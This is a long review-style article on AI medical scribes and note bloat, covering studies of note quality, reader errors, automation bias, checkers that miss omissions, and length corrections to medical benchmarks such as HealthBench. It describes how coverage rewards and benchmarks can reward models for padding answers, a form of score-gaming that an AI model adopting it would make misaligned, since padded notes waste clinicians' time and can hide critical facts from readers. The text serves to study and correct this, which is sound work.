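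The AI notes also scored lower on all ten qualities, including succinctness. HealthDay's *Lower Quality Scores Seen for AI Versus Human Generated Visit Notes* (2026) reports the largest gaps for thoroughness (1.23 points), organisation (1.06) and usefulness (1.03). Awesome Capital reports gaps of 0.9 for freedom from invented content and 0.7 for freedom from bias.

The gap for succinctness must have been smaller than 1.03, since it wasn't among the three largest. If the five cases counted equally, the gaps for all ten qualities would add up to about 8.6 points. The five gaps above account for 4.9 of those points, leaving an average of roughly 0.7 across the remaining five qualities, including succinctness.

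The AI notes therefore probably lost more on thoroughness than on succinctness. They were apparently wordier than the human notes and also left more out, so a length limit alone wouldn't have fixed them. We would expect a coverage reward to produce wordy but thorough notes instead.

Palm and colleagues compared one company's AI drafts with physicians' notes in five specialties. The AI notes scored higher on thoroughness and organisation but lower on succinctness, and 31% of them contained invented content, against 20% of the physicians' notes. The overall scores were nearly equal (4.20 out of 5 for AI and 4.25 for physicians), and reviewers preferred the AI note more often, by 47% to 39%. Some of the researchers worked for Suki AI, which sells a scribe. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* reports a smaller comparison, of 18 pairs of notes. The AI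 notes scored 37.06 out of 40 and the clinicians' notes 34.6, mainly because raters again found the AI notes more thorough and better organised.

These studies can't all describe AI scribes in general, because the tools, cases and recordings differed. Reddy and colleagues' contracts prevented them from interpreting results for individual vendors, so we can't tell whether all eleven tools were mediocre or a few were terrible. The human note takers also had an advantage, because they weren't writing under the pressures of a real clinic.

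Taylor Anderson, a clinical informatics fellow quoted in The Hospitalist, points out that the evaluation also didn't include the editing a clinician is supposed to do before a draft enters the chart. Anderson's own study of five scribes found an average of 3.0 errors per case that could cause moderate to severe harm, so the risk to patients depends heavily on how many of them a busy doctor catches.

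An editorial published with the evaluation called for future researchers to define the relative importance of the qualities. With equal weights, a high score for organisation can offset a low score for omitting a drug, which is the same kind of trade-off as in the Dutch comparison of discharge summaries.

### What the randomised trials measured

Two randomised trials appeared in *NEJM AI* in December 2025. In one, *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, assigned 238 physicians to use one of two AI scribes, DAX Copilot or Nabla, or to work as usual. The main outcome, time spent writing notes, fell by 9.5% with Nabla compared with the control group. The 1.7% fall with DAX Copilot could easily have been due to chance. Physicians used the tools in only about a third of visits, which probably reduced both effects.

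In surveys, physicians with either tool reported somewhat less burnout and a lighter workload. Work exhaustion, on a scale from 0 to 4, fell by 0.32 with DAX Copilot and 0.23 with Nabla relative to the control group, although the Nabla result could be due to chance. Users of both tools said that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally".

The other trial used a stepped-wedge design, in which everyone eventually gets the tool but starts on a randomly assigned date, so researchers can compare those who have started with those still waiting. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports the results for 66 clinicians over 24 weeks. The tool, made by Abridge, produced 38% of their 71,487 notes. Exhaustion and disengagement fell by 0.44 points on a five-point scale, and clinicians spent about 22 fewer minutes a day on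 notes. Professional coders also found that diagnostic billing codes were more accurate.

This trial did measure note quality, using the PDSQI-9, an adaptation of the PDQI-9 for AI summaries. Average ratings for the individual qualities ranged from 3.97 to 4.99 out of 5. These scores are good, but they don't show on their own whether the tool made notes better or worse.

Neither the two trials nor a large observational study reported how long the next doctor took to find something in a note, or whether that doctor made a mistake. The observational study, described in Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in EHR Documentation Time*, used more than two years of data from five American hospitals. Clinicians with access to a scribe spent 16 fewer minutes a day on documentation. The study did not assess note quality or patients' outcomes, according to ReachMD's *AI Scribes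 Linked to Modest EHR Time Reductions* (2026).

Hospitals buy scribes to help the people who write notes, so it is understandable that trials focus on those people. But a trial that measures only the writer's time would look successful even if every minute saved added two minutes of work for later readers. The trials give good reason to think that some scribes make doctors less exhausted, which is valuable in itself, but they don't show whether the notes are easier or safer to use.

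### Why the notes might be longer

We can't treat longer AI notes as further evidence for the behaviour premise, that models trained on coverage rewards write more and select less. Vendors rarely publish the rewards they use in training, so we don't know whether the companies behind these scribes used a coverage reward. None of these studies compares a scribe with the same model before its reward training.

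There are also two reasons for caution. First, Duggan and colleagues point out that notes get longer with human scribes too, who aren't trained by reinforcement learning. Second, notes were longer with DAX Copilot at Pennsylvania but shorter at Stanford. The Stanford comparison is weak, but if the difference is real, it probably depends more on how each hospital used the product than on how Nuance trained it.

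The simplest alternative explanation is that a scribe starts from a full transcript, so it has much more material to include. A doctor writing from memory at the end of a clinic has forgotten most of what the patient said, which acts as a crude form of selection. Clinicians at Pennsylvania said the drafts preserved details they would not have captured themselves. Some of these details will be useful, but one clinician found the drafts "still quite wordy", and another complained that they used lay terms, which often take more words, instead of medical ones.

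Templates may also affect note length. At Stanford, DAX Copilot filled four sections (history, examination, results, and assessment and plan) that doctors could embed in their existing templates. The note will grow if a hospital adds these sections without removing anything from the template, even if the draft is concise, but it may shrink if the draft replaces a long block of standard text. This might explain some of the disagreement between studies, though none of them tested it.

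Billing gives hospitals another reason to want detail. *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations*, which describes how the University of Wisconsin's health system set up the stepped-wedge trial, lists compliance with coding rules as one of five core components. American clinics are no longer paid more for recording a longer history, but a note still has to support the diagnoses and decisions on the bill. A vendor could add this detail with a prompt or a template, without changing the reward. However, American billing rules can't explain why Dutch notes got longer.

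Instructions to the model can also change a note without further training. In Singapore, *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* studied a scribe that a hospital had built on OpenAI's GPT-4o without training the model further. Clinicians supplied their own prompts. A doctor who asks such a system for a comprehensive note will probably get a longer one than a doctor who asks for the main problem and the plan.

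Even in that case, a reward could be part of the cause, though not a coverage reward for clinical notes. OpenAI had already trained GPT-4o to produce responses that people prefer, and if the people judging them favoured long answers, a scribe built on GPT-4o might also write long notes.

A vendor could tell these explanations apart with fairly little effort. It could generate notes for a few hundred recorded visits with the model before and after its reward training, using the same transcripts, prompts and templates. If only the later notes were bloated, the training would be the likely cause. If both sets were equally bloated, the vendor should look first at the prompts and templates.

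## How long records lead readers into error

A note's length, whatever its cause, affects patients only if it changes what a reader does. The premise that longer documents cause readers to miss things covers the first half of that causal chain.

1. Extra text makes the reader search for longer or skim.
2. The reader misses an important fact, or picks up one that is out of date.
3. The reader does the wrong thing as a result.
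4. The patient comes to harm.

Suppose the family doctor has two minutes for Note B and stops reading before sentence 23, where the blood thinner first appears. The patient asks for something for a sore knee, the doctor prescribes ibuprofen, and the patient bleeds. But the doctor might read to the end, the patient might mention the blood thinner, a pharmacist might question the prescription, or the patient might take the ibuprofen without bleeding. Evidence that one step happens therefore doesn't show that the next one does.

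### Experiments on readers

The most direct experiment comes from intensive care. Twenty critical care doctors, from trainees to senior staff, each reviewed the records of eight patients. The researchers told the doctors that each patient was actively bleeding and asked them to answer clinical questions from the record. The doctors used either the standard electronic record or a new display that put the most valuable data first and grouped them by body system, in random order.

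| Median result | Standard record | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Data points per patient | 1,008 | 102 |
| Time on the first patient | 145 seconds | 93 seconds |
| Time on the fourth patient | 112 seconds | 54 seconds |
| Self-rated workload (higher is worse) | 58 | 38.8 |
| Errors per doctor | 2 | 0.5 |

This is good evidence for the first two links. Every doctor used both displays, so the difference can't be due to one group having weaker doctors. But the new display removed nine tenths of the data and also reorganised the rest, and either change might have prevented the errors.

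The display also suited the questions. Its designers based it on what intensive care doctors need to know, and bleeding is a common problem in intensive care. If an answer had depended on one of the 900 or so data points that the display left out, the doctors using it would presumably have done worse. So the experiment supports careful selection more than brevity.

A second simulation suggests that a record's layout can cause errors without slowing physicians down. *Association of the Usability of Electronic Health Records With Cognitive Workload* compared how physicians dealt with patients' test results using either an ordinary record or an enhanced one. Average performance was 68% with the ordinary record and 98% with the enhanced one, though both took about four minutes. Most of the difference came from patients who had missed a follow-up appointment. Physicians using the ordinary record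 dealt appropriately with only 37% of these patients' critical results.

Physicians in the two groups rated their workload about the same, but those with the ordinary record blinked less often, which the researchers treat as a sign of greater mental effort. If that is right, readers may not notice that a record is making them worse at their jobs, and surveys of how overloaded doctors feel could miss part of the problem.

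Doctors skim parts of the notes they read. Brown, Marquard and colleagues (2014), in *What Do Physicians Read (and Ignore) in Electronic Progress Notes?*, tracked the eyes of ten hospital doctors as they read three notes, then had them give a simulated spoken handoff for each patient. The doctors spent the most time on the "Impression and Plan" and read it very slowly. They read medication lists, vital signs and laboratory results very quickly, even when those sections were longer. Only 9% of what they said in the handoffs came from outside the impression and plan.

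This gives some support to the idea that a reader can skip whatever is unnecessary. If the plan contains everything that matters, a long list of normal results below it takes the reader a few seconds to skim. But skimming fails when the plan is incomplete, and Grattan and colleagues found that most of the errors in copied text were omissions and that most were in the assessment and plan. If Note B had listed the blood thinner only among the medications, the drug would have been in one of the sections that doctors read fastest. Brown and colleagues didn't count errors, so we don't know whether skimming did these ten doctors any harm.

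Reading time varies a great deal. *Electronic health record note review in an outpatient specialty clinic* found that ophthalmologists and their staff did very little manual review of notes, and questioned whether progress notes are of much clinical use in that specialty. By contrast, the 29 physicians in *Physicians’ use of a digital tool with information views*, from October 2026, spent an average of 24 minutes reviewing the charts of complex patients, with a range of 9 to 57 minutes. An extra page may therefore add a lot of work for a careful reader, though it makes no difference if nobody opens the note.

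None of these experiments varied only the length of a note. There seems to be no published study comparing what doctors miss in a short note with what other doctors miss in the same note with padding.

### Missed test results

Researchers have studied overload outside the laboratory mainly through alerts, the messages that notify clinicians of new test results. Singh, Spitzmueller and Petersen (2013), in *Information overload and missed test results in electronic health record–based settings*, surveyed primary care clinicians in the US Department of Veterans Affairs. According to I.M. Matters' *‘Information overload’ may cause missed EHR alerts* (2013), 2,590 clinicians replied, about half of those invited. They reported a median of 63 alerts a day, and 69.6% said this was more than they could manage effectively. In the previous year, 29.8% had missed a result, which delayed a patient's care.

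Clinicians who said they received more alerts than they could manage had 2.2 times the odds of reporting that they had missed a result. However, the number of alerts that clinicians reported receiving each day was unrelated to whether they had missed a result, so this is not clear evidence that overload causes errors.

One explanation is that overload depends on more than volume. A clinician with a quiet afternoon and a good assistant may manage sixty alerts that would overwhelm one with neither. Consistent with this, clinicians who found the record easy to use had lower odds of missing a result (odds ratio 0.64). Another explanation is that clinicians who have missed a result tend to blame the alerts afterwards, in which case the correlation is weak evidence about the cause. The survey can't separate these explanations, and Singh and colleagues warned that reducing the number of alerts might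 not be enough on its own.

Later writers have been less careful about causal claims. *Investigation of Information Overload in Electronic Health Records*, a plan for an eye-tracking study, states that too much information contributes to risks "such as 30% of providers missing test results". That figure looks like the 29.8% from the VA survey, which could not assess causation.

The evidence is clearer that missed results delay treatment. *The frequency of missed test results and associated treatment delays*, an earlier VA survey, found that almost a third of primary care clinicians had seen at least one patient in the previous two weeks with a clinically important treatment delay because of a missed result. Cancer was the diagnosis most often delayed. This supports the last two links of the chain, regardless of what caused the misses.

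Investigations of individual cases link the volume of information more closely to errors. *Assessment of Health Information Technology–Related Outpatient Diagnostic Delays* reviewed the VA's own inquiries into late diagnoses. One clinician received more than 100 notifications a day and missed test results. Another, covering for an absent colleague, received more than 200 in one day and missed an abnormal result. A third worked through several results at once, overlooked a positive stool test and so never ordered a colonoscopy.

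But the same inquiries include biopsy results that nobody received because they were sent to a clinician on maternity leave, and a shorter inbox would not have helped. The inquiries also started from known failures, so we can't learn from them how many clinicians handle 100 notifications a day without missing anything.

Clinicians also have to act on each alert, or at least dismiss it, while they can skip a paragraph in a note after a glance. Results about alerts may therefore overstate the danger of long notes. They may also understate it, because a critical alert arrives as a separate item, while the mention of the pneumonia patient's nodule could be in the middle of a paragraph about oxygen.

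### Copied and outdated facts

Outdated information in a record can also mislead readers. *Addressing Note Bloat* (Genes, Sills and colleagues, 2025) quotes two cases from a database of malpractice claims. In the first, a doctor copied a patient's history from an earlier note that didn't mention amiodarone, a heart drug with serious side effects, and this delayed the discovery that the drug was poisoning the patient. In the second, software copied indomethacin, an anti-inflammatory painkiller, from an outdated medication list into a note, and clinicians wrongly concluded that the patient was taking it.

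In the amiodarone case, copied text led to a delayed diagnosis. But the error was an omission, and a short note copied from the same source would have had the same gap. The indomethacin case is closer to an error caused by bloat, because it involved text that nobody had chosen to include. One wrong line in a brief note could have misled the reader just as badly, though.

The pneumonia patient could easily suffer a similar error. Suppose ward staff copied "takes a blood-pressure tablet every morning" from note to note until the hospital stopped the tablet because of the swelling. If even one copy of that six-word line ends up in the discharge summary, the family doctor may renew the prescription.

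Cases like these show that copied errors can harm patients. We can't use them to estimate how often this happens, because a claims database leaves out errors that somebody caught and patients who never sued. They also don't show that longer notes are worse, and Grattan and colleagues found that longer notes did not contain more errors in intensive care.

### Why the evidence can't isolate length

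Outside experiments, long records differ from short ones in several ways at once. A patient with six diseases has a longer record than a patient with one, and more drugs and results that a doctor could confuse or miss. A doctor with too many patients may copy more text and make more mistakes from lack of sleep. Copying also adds length, repetition and stale facts at the same time, so when a study finds more errors in heavily copied records, it is hard to tell which of these was responsible.

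An experiment could separate the effect of length from the effect of bloat. Researchers might write three longer versions of Note A, one padded with true but irrelevant sentences, one with repeats, and one with minor facts the reader might want. Each version would mention the blood thinner in the same place. Each doctor would get one of the four notes at random, with the same limited time to read it, and then decide what to prescribe for the sore knee. If all three longer versions led to more ibuprofen prescriptions, the problem would be length itself, but if only the padded and repetitive versions did, it would be bloat.

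Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (November 2026) ran a similar test on language models in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*. They gave models the records of 300 hospital patients and asked for an account of each stay. They then lengthened the records, in some cases until half the text was new, and compared the results.

Copied human notes and template text made little difference, even at that length. Another model's summaries of earlier notes did more damage. When these summaries filled half the record, an automated judge rated accuracy 0.47 points lower on a five-point scale than it did for records with the same amount of copied text. All seven models that read the records also produced accounts that overlapped less with the clinicians' versions. The effect was modest, about half the normal variation between two attempts by the same model.

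To test whether AI wording caused the damage, the researchers had a model rephrase copied notes without changing their content. The rephrasing had no effect, so the damage must have come from what the AI summaries contained. Perhaps a summary leaves out information, and the next model relies on what remains instead of returning to the original notes.

For language models that read medical records, these results are evidence against treating length as the main danger. They don't show that padding is harmless to doctors, who, unlike models, get tired and have other patients waiting.

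### Doctors who check AI drafts

A doctor who reviews an AI draft reads it to find mistakes. The hospital doctor who signs Note B already knows the patient, while the family doctor reads it to learn about the patient. The reviewer can see a false statement on the page, but to notice an omission, they have to remember the missing fact or go back to the chart. A long, polished draft might make both seem unnecessary.

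Experiments with planted errors show that clinicians often accept bad advice from a computer. The review *Augmentation or erosion*, published in October 2026, describes a study in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

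*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which researchers planted errors in ChatGPT's recommendations for three of six imaginary patients. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate its output. Those who received the flawed advice still scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

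These experiments tested diagnostic advice, not draft notes. The mammogram study is still useful here because the AI's output was a single category, so readers can evidently miss an AI's mistake even without a long document to read.

*Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization*, a study from NYU Langone, found that residents edited a smaller share of a language model's drafts than of physicians' own. The model's drafts were at least as complete and concise, but they contained more invented content, and senior doctors found more inaccuracies in them. In Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*, the study's lead author, William Small, warns that AI can lead clinicians to believe its output is correct.

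Clinicians reject many of the worst drafts. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* examined AI replies to patients' messages and found an average of 0.27 errors per draft that clinicians used, against 0.69 per draft that they didn't. But the errors in the drafts they used were more often subtle failures of clinical reasoning, many of them omissions, such as not escalating a patient's care or not saying what to do if symptoms got worse. An AI system counted the errors, so the exact numbers may be somewhat off.

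In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine eye doctors answered 144 questions about cataract surgery. Telling the model what to change took less effort than editing the text directly, but it was less precise and introduced errors.

The closest evidence on whether length makes review worse comes from a study of 146,000 conversations between patients and their primary care doctors, described in Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026). The researchers compared AI replies with doctors' own and concluded that editing a draft may take longer than writing a reply. Shryock's *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* reports that the drafts were often too long, failed to ask follow-up questions and contained irrelevant or inaccurate details that doctors had to catch. These findings show how bloat can waste a reviewer's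 time, but not how many errors got past the reviewer. No published study seems to have planted the same error in a short draft and a long one.

Giving the checking to another model may not help much with omissions. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested eight designs of automated checker on 500 pairs of clinical notes in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. One note in each pair was clean, and the other had a single planted error. They measured how often each design gave the flawed note the lower score, where 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin. The results ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was an addition or alteration, but only from 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission.

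They explain that the question "is anything missing?" gives the model nothing to check. The checkers improved when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. This method is effectively a coverage checklist, so the improvement is a fair point in favour of using one. The most sensitive version still flagged only 36.9% of the notes with omissions, along with 6.2% of the clean ones.

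### Can readers search instead?

The first objection is that nobody needs to read a long record from beginning to end. A doctor who wants to know about blood thinners can search for them without reading thirty unnecessary sentences.

Search helps only a reader who already has a question. The family doctor has no reason to search for a lung nodule a scan found by chance, or for a culture the hospital sent on the last day. Critical items are often critical because the reader doesn't know about them. Repetition can also mislead someone who does search. If the ward copied an entry for a blood-pressure tablet into twelve daily notes and then recorded once that the patient had stopped taking it, a search for the drug returns twelve outdated results and only one correct one.

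There seem to be no trials of ordinary keyword search. The closest is a Duke University trial of Scout, an AI tool that answers questions about a patient's record and links each claim to its source. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, Gao, Balu and colleagues asked 20 clinicians and other staff to complete realistic tasks for ten patients each, half with Scout and half with the ordinary record alone. Scout cut the average time by 37.6%, from 9.7 minutes to 6.0.

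Senior physicians then graded the completed tasks without knowing who had used Scout. Work done with Scout was about as accurate and relevant as work done without it, and scored 0.84 points higher for completeness on a 0-to-10 scale. This is evidence that a good tool can reduce the burden on readers without shortening the record.

The researchers told participants what to look for, which is when search should work best, but old information still got through. Of the 187 Scout claims the researchers checked by hand, six lacked proper support, and some of these relied on outdated facts that newer documents contradicted. The team also says it still needs to study omissions in more detail.

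When Duke let staff use Scout in their daily work, 54% of their 6,641 requests were for summaries or broad reviews of the chart. In most cases, they seem to have wanted the tool to pick out what was important.

### Can an AI summarise the record?

That suggests a better reply, that the record can grow if a model summarises it for each reader. There is decent evidence for this. In *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, reviewers who didn't know who had written each summary rated a model's one-line summaries above physicians' for accuracy, completeness and usefulness. The model's performance also stayed stable however many notes it had to read, which matters if records are allowed to grow.

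Other comparisons are closer. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* used simulated primary care records, and reviewers rated the AI's summary higher in 25 of 70 cases. They found 11 inaccuracies in the AI summaries and 12 in the clinicians'. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* compared summaries for 100 hospital stays. Reviewers liked the two kinds equally, but the AI versions contained more errors. The potential for harm was low for both kinds but higher for the AI versions, at 0.84 against 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 7.

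The most common errors are omissions. Stanford's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) reports a pilot in which a tool drafted summaries for patients on one hospital unit. Physicians gave feedback on 100 drafts and found omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and invented content in 2%, according to TechTarget. They judged that 88% of the unedited drafts had no potential for harm. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* collected 147 sets of comments from ten physicians and was also positive overall. The physicians complained more often about missing or confusing information than about invented content, although one summary changed a patient's "moderate" heart valve disease to "severe".

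These figures count only the omissions that physicians noticed, so the true rates may be higher. The medical reference service epocrates gives three reasons for the omissions in the Stanford drafts. Some facts arose after the tool had written its overnight draft, some were in laboratory data outside the notes, and some were details that the model didn't recognise as important. Running the tool again at discharge could solve the first problem, and connecting it to more data could solve the second. The third is a failure of judgement, and newer models may judge importance better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, the older model that the tool ran on.

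Omissions from a summary matter more once readers stop checking the chart. In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, physicians answered questions about patients with both the chart and an AI summary available, and relied on the summary alone for 69.5% of the questions. The share was only 27.6% for questions about reasons to avoid ACE inhibitors, blood-pressure drugs that can make the lips and tongue swell. Physicians may have used good judgement in checking the chart more often for these questions, or the summaries may not have contained the answer.

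A summary can also inherit errors from the record. HLTH (2026) reports that several models repeated dangerous advice, such as telling a patient with a bleeding oesophagus to drink cold milk, because it appeared in what looked like a hospital note. Liu and colleagues tested a subtler error by inserting a tentative diagnosis that the record didn't support. Their main model repeated the diagnosis in 24.6% of summaries when it was related to the patient's illness and in 16.1% when it wasn't. The model nearly always presented it as only a possibility, but standard measures of summary quality didn't detect the change. A clinician reviewed seven of the repeated diagnoses that were clearly unsupported and thought five would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment.

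NYU Langone responded to automation bias by linking each fact in a summary to its source, and Scout does the same. Links are a sensible way to catch invented facts, and they may help with stale ones if the reader checks the date. They don't help readers notice omissions, because a fact that isn't in the summary has no link.

This reply is also an odd defence of coverage rewards, because it depends on a model that can pick out what the reader needs from a bloated record. A model trained to select well could have written a better note in the first place, and if developers train the model to maximise coverage instead, its summaries may be bloated too.

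### How much of the chain holds

The first link is fairly secure. Doctors took longer with the fuller intensive care record, and eye-tracking shows that they hurry through the long sections of notes. One good randomised experiment tested the second link, but it compared a well-chosen display with a full one, so it supports the claim that poor selection causes errors. The claim that length alone causes errors has not been tested in human readers. The third and fourth links rest on one simulation, surveys and individual cases. This evidence makes it very likely that missed and outdated facts sometimes harm patients, but it doesn't show how often bloat is the reason. The 2025 eye-tracking plan correctly states that the mechanisms of overload and their link to patient safety "are not understood".

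Part of the explanation is that harm is hard to measure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that bloat doubles a reader's chance of missing a critical item from 5% to 10%, that one miss in five leads to a wrong action, and that one wrong action in ten harms the patient. Harm then rises from 0.1% of patients to 0.2%. A conventional trial would need about 23,500 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase. To have the same chance of detecting the increase in missed items, it would need only about 430 readers in each group, each reading one note. Researchers can therefore test whether padded notes make doctors miss a critical item, such as a blood thinner, without waiting for proof of harm.

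## Correcting scores for length

Developers can discourage padding even though nobody has measured how often it makes a doctor miss something. The easiest way is to lower the scores of long responses, because counting characters, unlike writing absence-based criteria, doesn't require predicting what models will pad their responses with.

### A length allowance for each fact

Researchers in information retrieval tried a version of this more than twenty years ago. In 2003 the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of evaluations that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology organises, set systems questions such as "What is a golden parachute?" Assessors listed the facts a good answer might contain and marked some of them as vital. Recall was the share of the vital facts that an answer included. The other listed facts didn't add to recall, but every listed fact, vital or not,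 gave the answer an allowance of 100 characters, not counting spaces. An answer within its allowance had a precision of 1. For a longer answer,

precision = allowance / length.

The final score was an average of precision (P) and recall (R) that treated recall as five times as important:

F = 26PR / (25P + R).

Suppose that every sentence in the three pneumonia notes has 100 characters, and that the four critical items are the vital facts.

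| Note | Length | Allowance | Precision | Recall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 500 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| B | 4,000 | 1,000 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| C | 1,000 | 900 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Unlike the coverage reward, this puts the notes in the right order. Minor facts can't make up for the blood thinner missing from Note C, because they add to the note's allowance but not to its recall.

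The penalty for length is small, though. Note B is five times as long as Note A but scores only 0.08 lower. In the 2003 evaluation, a baseline that did little more than return sentences mentioning the subject outscored nearly all the competing systems. The following year, the organisers reduced the weight on recall from five to three. With that weight, Note A would score 0.94 and Note B 0.77.

### OpenAI's adjustment

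OpenAI now corrects for length on its two medical benchmarks, HealthBench and HealthBench Professional. HealthBench includes conversations with patients as well as clinicians, while HealthBench Professional is smaller and covers only clinicians' work. OpenAI selected the 525 tasks in HealthBench Professional from 15,079 conversations with clinicians, and 191 of the tasks are deliberate attempts to make a model fail (Cruz and Rey-Blanco, 2026, *MDIA*). On both benchmarks, a response earns points for each positive criterion it meets and loses points for each negative one. Its score is the total divided by the positive points available.

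In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), a report on the testing of a new family of models, the company concedes that both benchmarks "can reward longer responses". OpenAI therefore reports an adjusted score as well:

adjusted score = raw score − k × (length − 2,000) / 500.

Length is in characters, and scores run from 0 to 100. A response of 2,000 characters keeps its raw score. Longer responses lose points and shorter ones gain them, at a rate k of 2.99 points on HealthBench, 3.92 on HealthBench Hard (a subset of 1,000 difficult conversations) and 1.47 on HealthBench Professional.

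The table gives HealthBench results for the eight models in that report and for GPT-6 Astra. The Astra figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and include the correction OpenAI made on 22 September 2026, after it found a mistake in its test setup.

| Model | Raw score | Average length | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 63.1 | 2,904 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 64.2 | 4,222 | 50.9 |
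| GPT-5.2 | 60.7 | 2,645 | 56.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.7 | 2,275 | 54.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.4 | 2,313 | 56.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.6 | 1,764 | 57.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 58.7 | 2,285 | 57.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.4 | 1,930 | 55.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 56.9 | 1,760 | 58.3 |

GPT-5.1 has the best raw score, 64.2, but the worst adjusted score, 50.9. Its average answer is 2,222 characters over the reference length. The correction subtracts 2.99 points for every 500 characters over, so GPT-5.1 loses 13.3 points.

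GPT-5.1's adjusted score and rank depend heavily on the size of the length penalty. At 1.47 points per 500 characters, the rate for HealthBench Professional, it would score 57.7 and come fourth of the original eight instead of last. The adjusted score alone is therefore not enough to show that GPT-5.1's extra text was bloat.

HealthBench Professional provides better evidence. GPT-5.1 again wrote the longest answers of the eight models (4,863 characters) but had the lowest raw score (48.0), so writing more didn't help it even before the adjustment for length.

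The adjustment also changes how much the models seem to have improved. From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, the adjusted score on HealthBench rose by only 0.6 points, while the adjusted score on the newer HealthBench Professional rose from 46.2 to 64.7. OpenAI thinks the older HealthBench is close to the point where noise hides any further improvement, and recommends HealthBench Professional for comparing its best models.

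### Does the same model score higher when it writes more?

Comparing different models can't settle this, because a model that writes more may also know more. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead varied the length of the same models' answers in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*. They gave DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max 406 clinical scenarios and asked for an interpretation that was concise but complete, of unspecified length, or detailed. DeepSeek's median answer grew from about 506 characters when asked to be concise to 1,905 when asked for detail, and Qwen's grew from 824 to 2,519.

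Both models' scores rose with length, even though longer answers had more chances to include one of the listed safety-critical errors, any of which reduced the score to zero.

To estimate the size of the effect, the researchers fitted a straight line to each model's average score against its average length under the three requests, separately for standardised cases and real laboratory reports. The four slopes ranged from 4.2 to 7.9 points per 1,000 characters on a 100-point scale, with an average of 5.8. That average equals 2.9 points per 500 characters, almost exactly OpenAI's rate for HealthBench. The match is probably a coincidence, because these answers were in Chinese, where a character carries much more meaning than a letter does in English.

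Zhao and colleagues then used the average slope to adjust the scores of ten models. The ranking on laboratory reports didn't change. On the standardised cases, Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro lost second place to Kimi-K3, but the order stayed much the same. Length therefore explained little of the difference between these models, even though it clearly affected each model's score.

They warn that their adjustment doesn't remove the influence of length. The slope came from two models and may not fit the other eight. On the standardised cases, DeepSeek's slope was nearly twice Qwen's, so a single rate would correct too little for DeepSeek and too much for Qwen. A request for detail also changes what an answer says. If the detailed version adds a dose that the doctor needs, it deserves its higher score, but the adjustment takes away part of the increase.

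### Medical training that made answers longer

*MeditronFO* (Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues, 2026) trained six general-purpose models on about 534,000 medical questions with answers written by another model. The models learned by imitating these answers, without a coverage reward. Afterwards, all six wrote longer answers and scored higher on HealthBench, and four of them improved most in completeness.

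The researchers checked how much of each gain remained after adjusting for length. They used a rate of 1.47 points per 500 characters, but OpenAI's system cards give 2.99 for this benchmark. The last column below applies the higher rate to their figures.

| Model | Extra characters | Raw gain | Gain at 1.47 | Gain at 2.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-32B | 2,030 | +15.0 | +9.1 | +2.9 |
| EuroLLM-9B | 2,509 | +15.3 | +8.0 | +0.3 |
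| Apertus-8B | 3,380 | +16.1 | +6.1 | −4.1 |
| Apertus-70B | 1,810 | +10.0 | +4.6 | −0.8 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 760 | +0.8 | −1.4 | −3.7 |
| EuroLLM-22B | 2,301 | +3.5 | −3.3 | −10.3 |

At the lower rate, about half of the overall gain remains and two of the six models get worse. At the higher rate, four get worse and only OLMo-2-32B clearly improves. The last column is rough, because Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues used a more lenient grader than OpenAI's, and the right rate may depend on the grader.

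A separate test suggests that much of this training was useful. Three language models judged pairs of answers to 516 cases written by clinicians. Counting ties as half, their majority verdict favoured the trained Apertus-70B over its original version 89.7% of the time. It favoured the trained Gemma-3-27B 71.0% of the time, although that model's adjusted HealthBench score had fallen. The judges' preferences had almost no correlation with length for either model. In an earlier check, their majority verdict matched clinicians' unanimous preferences in about three quarters of cases.

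The judges may have overlooked the time a busy doctor would need to read the longer answers. Or the extra text may have been useful, and the adjustment penalized it too heavily. The adjusted score would be the same in both cases, so readers can't tell from it which explanation is right.

### A system designed around the penalty

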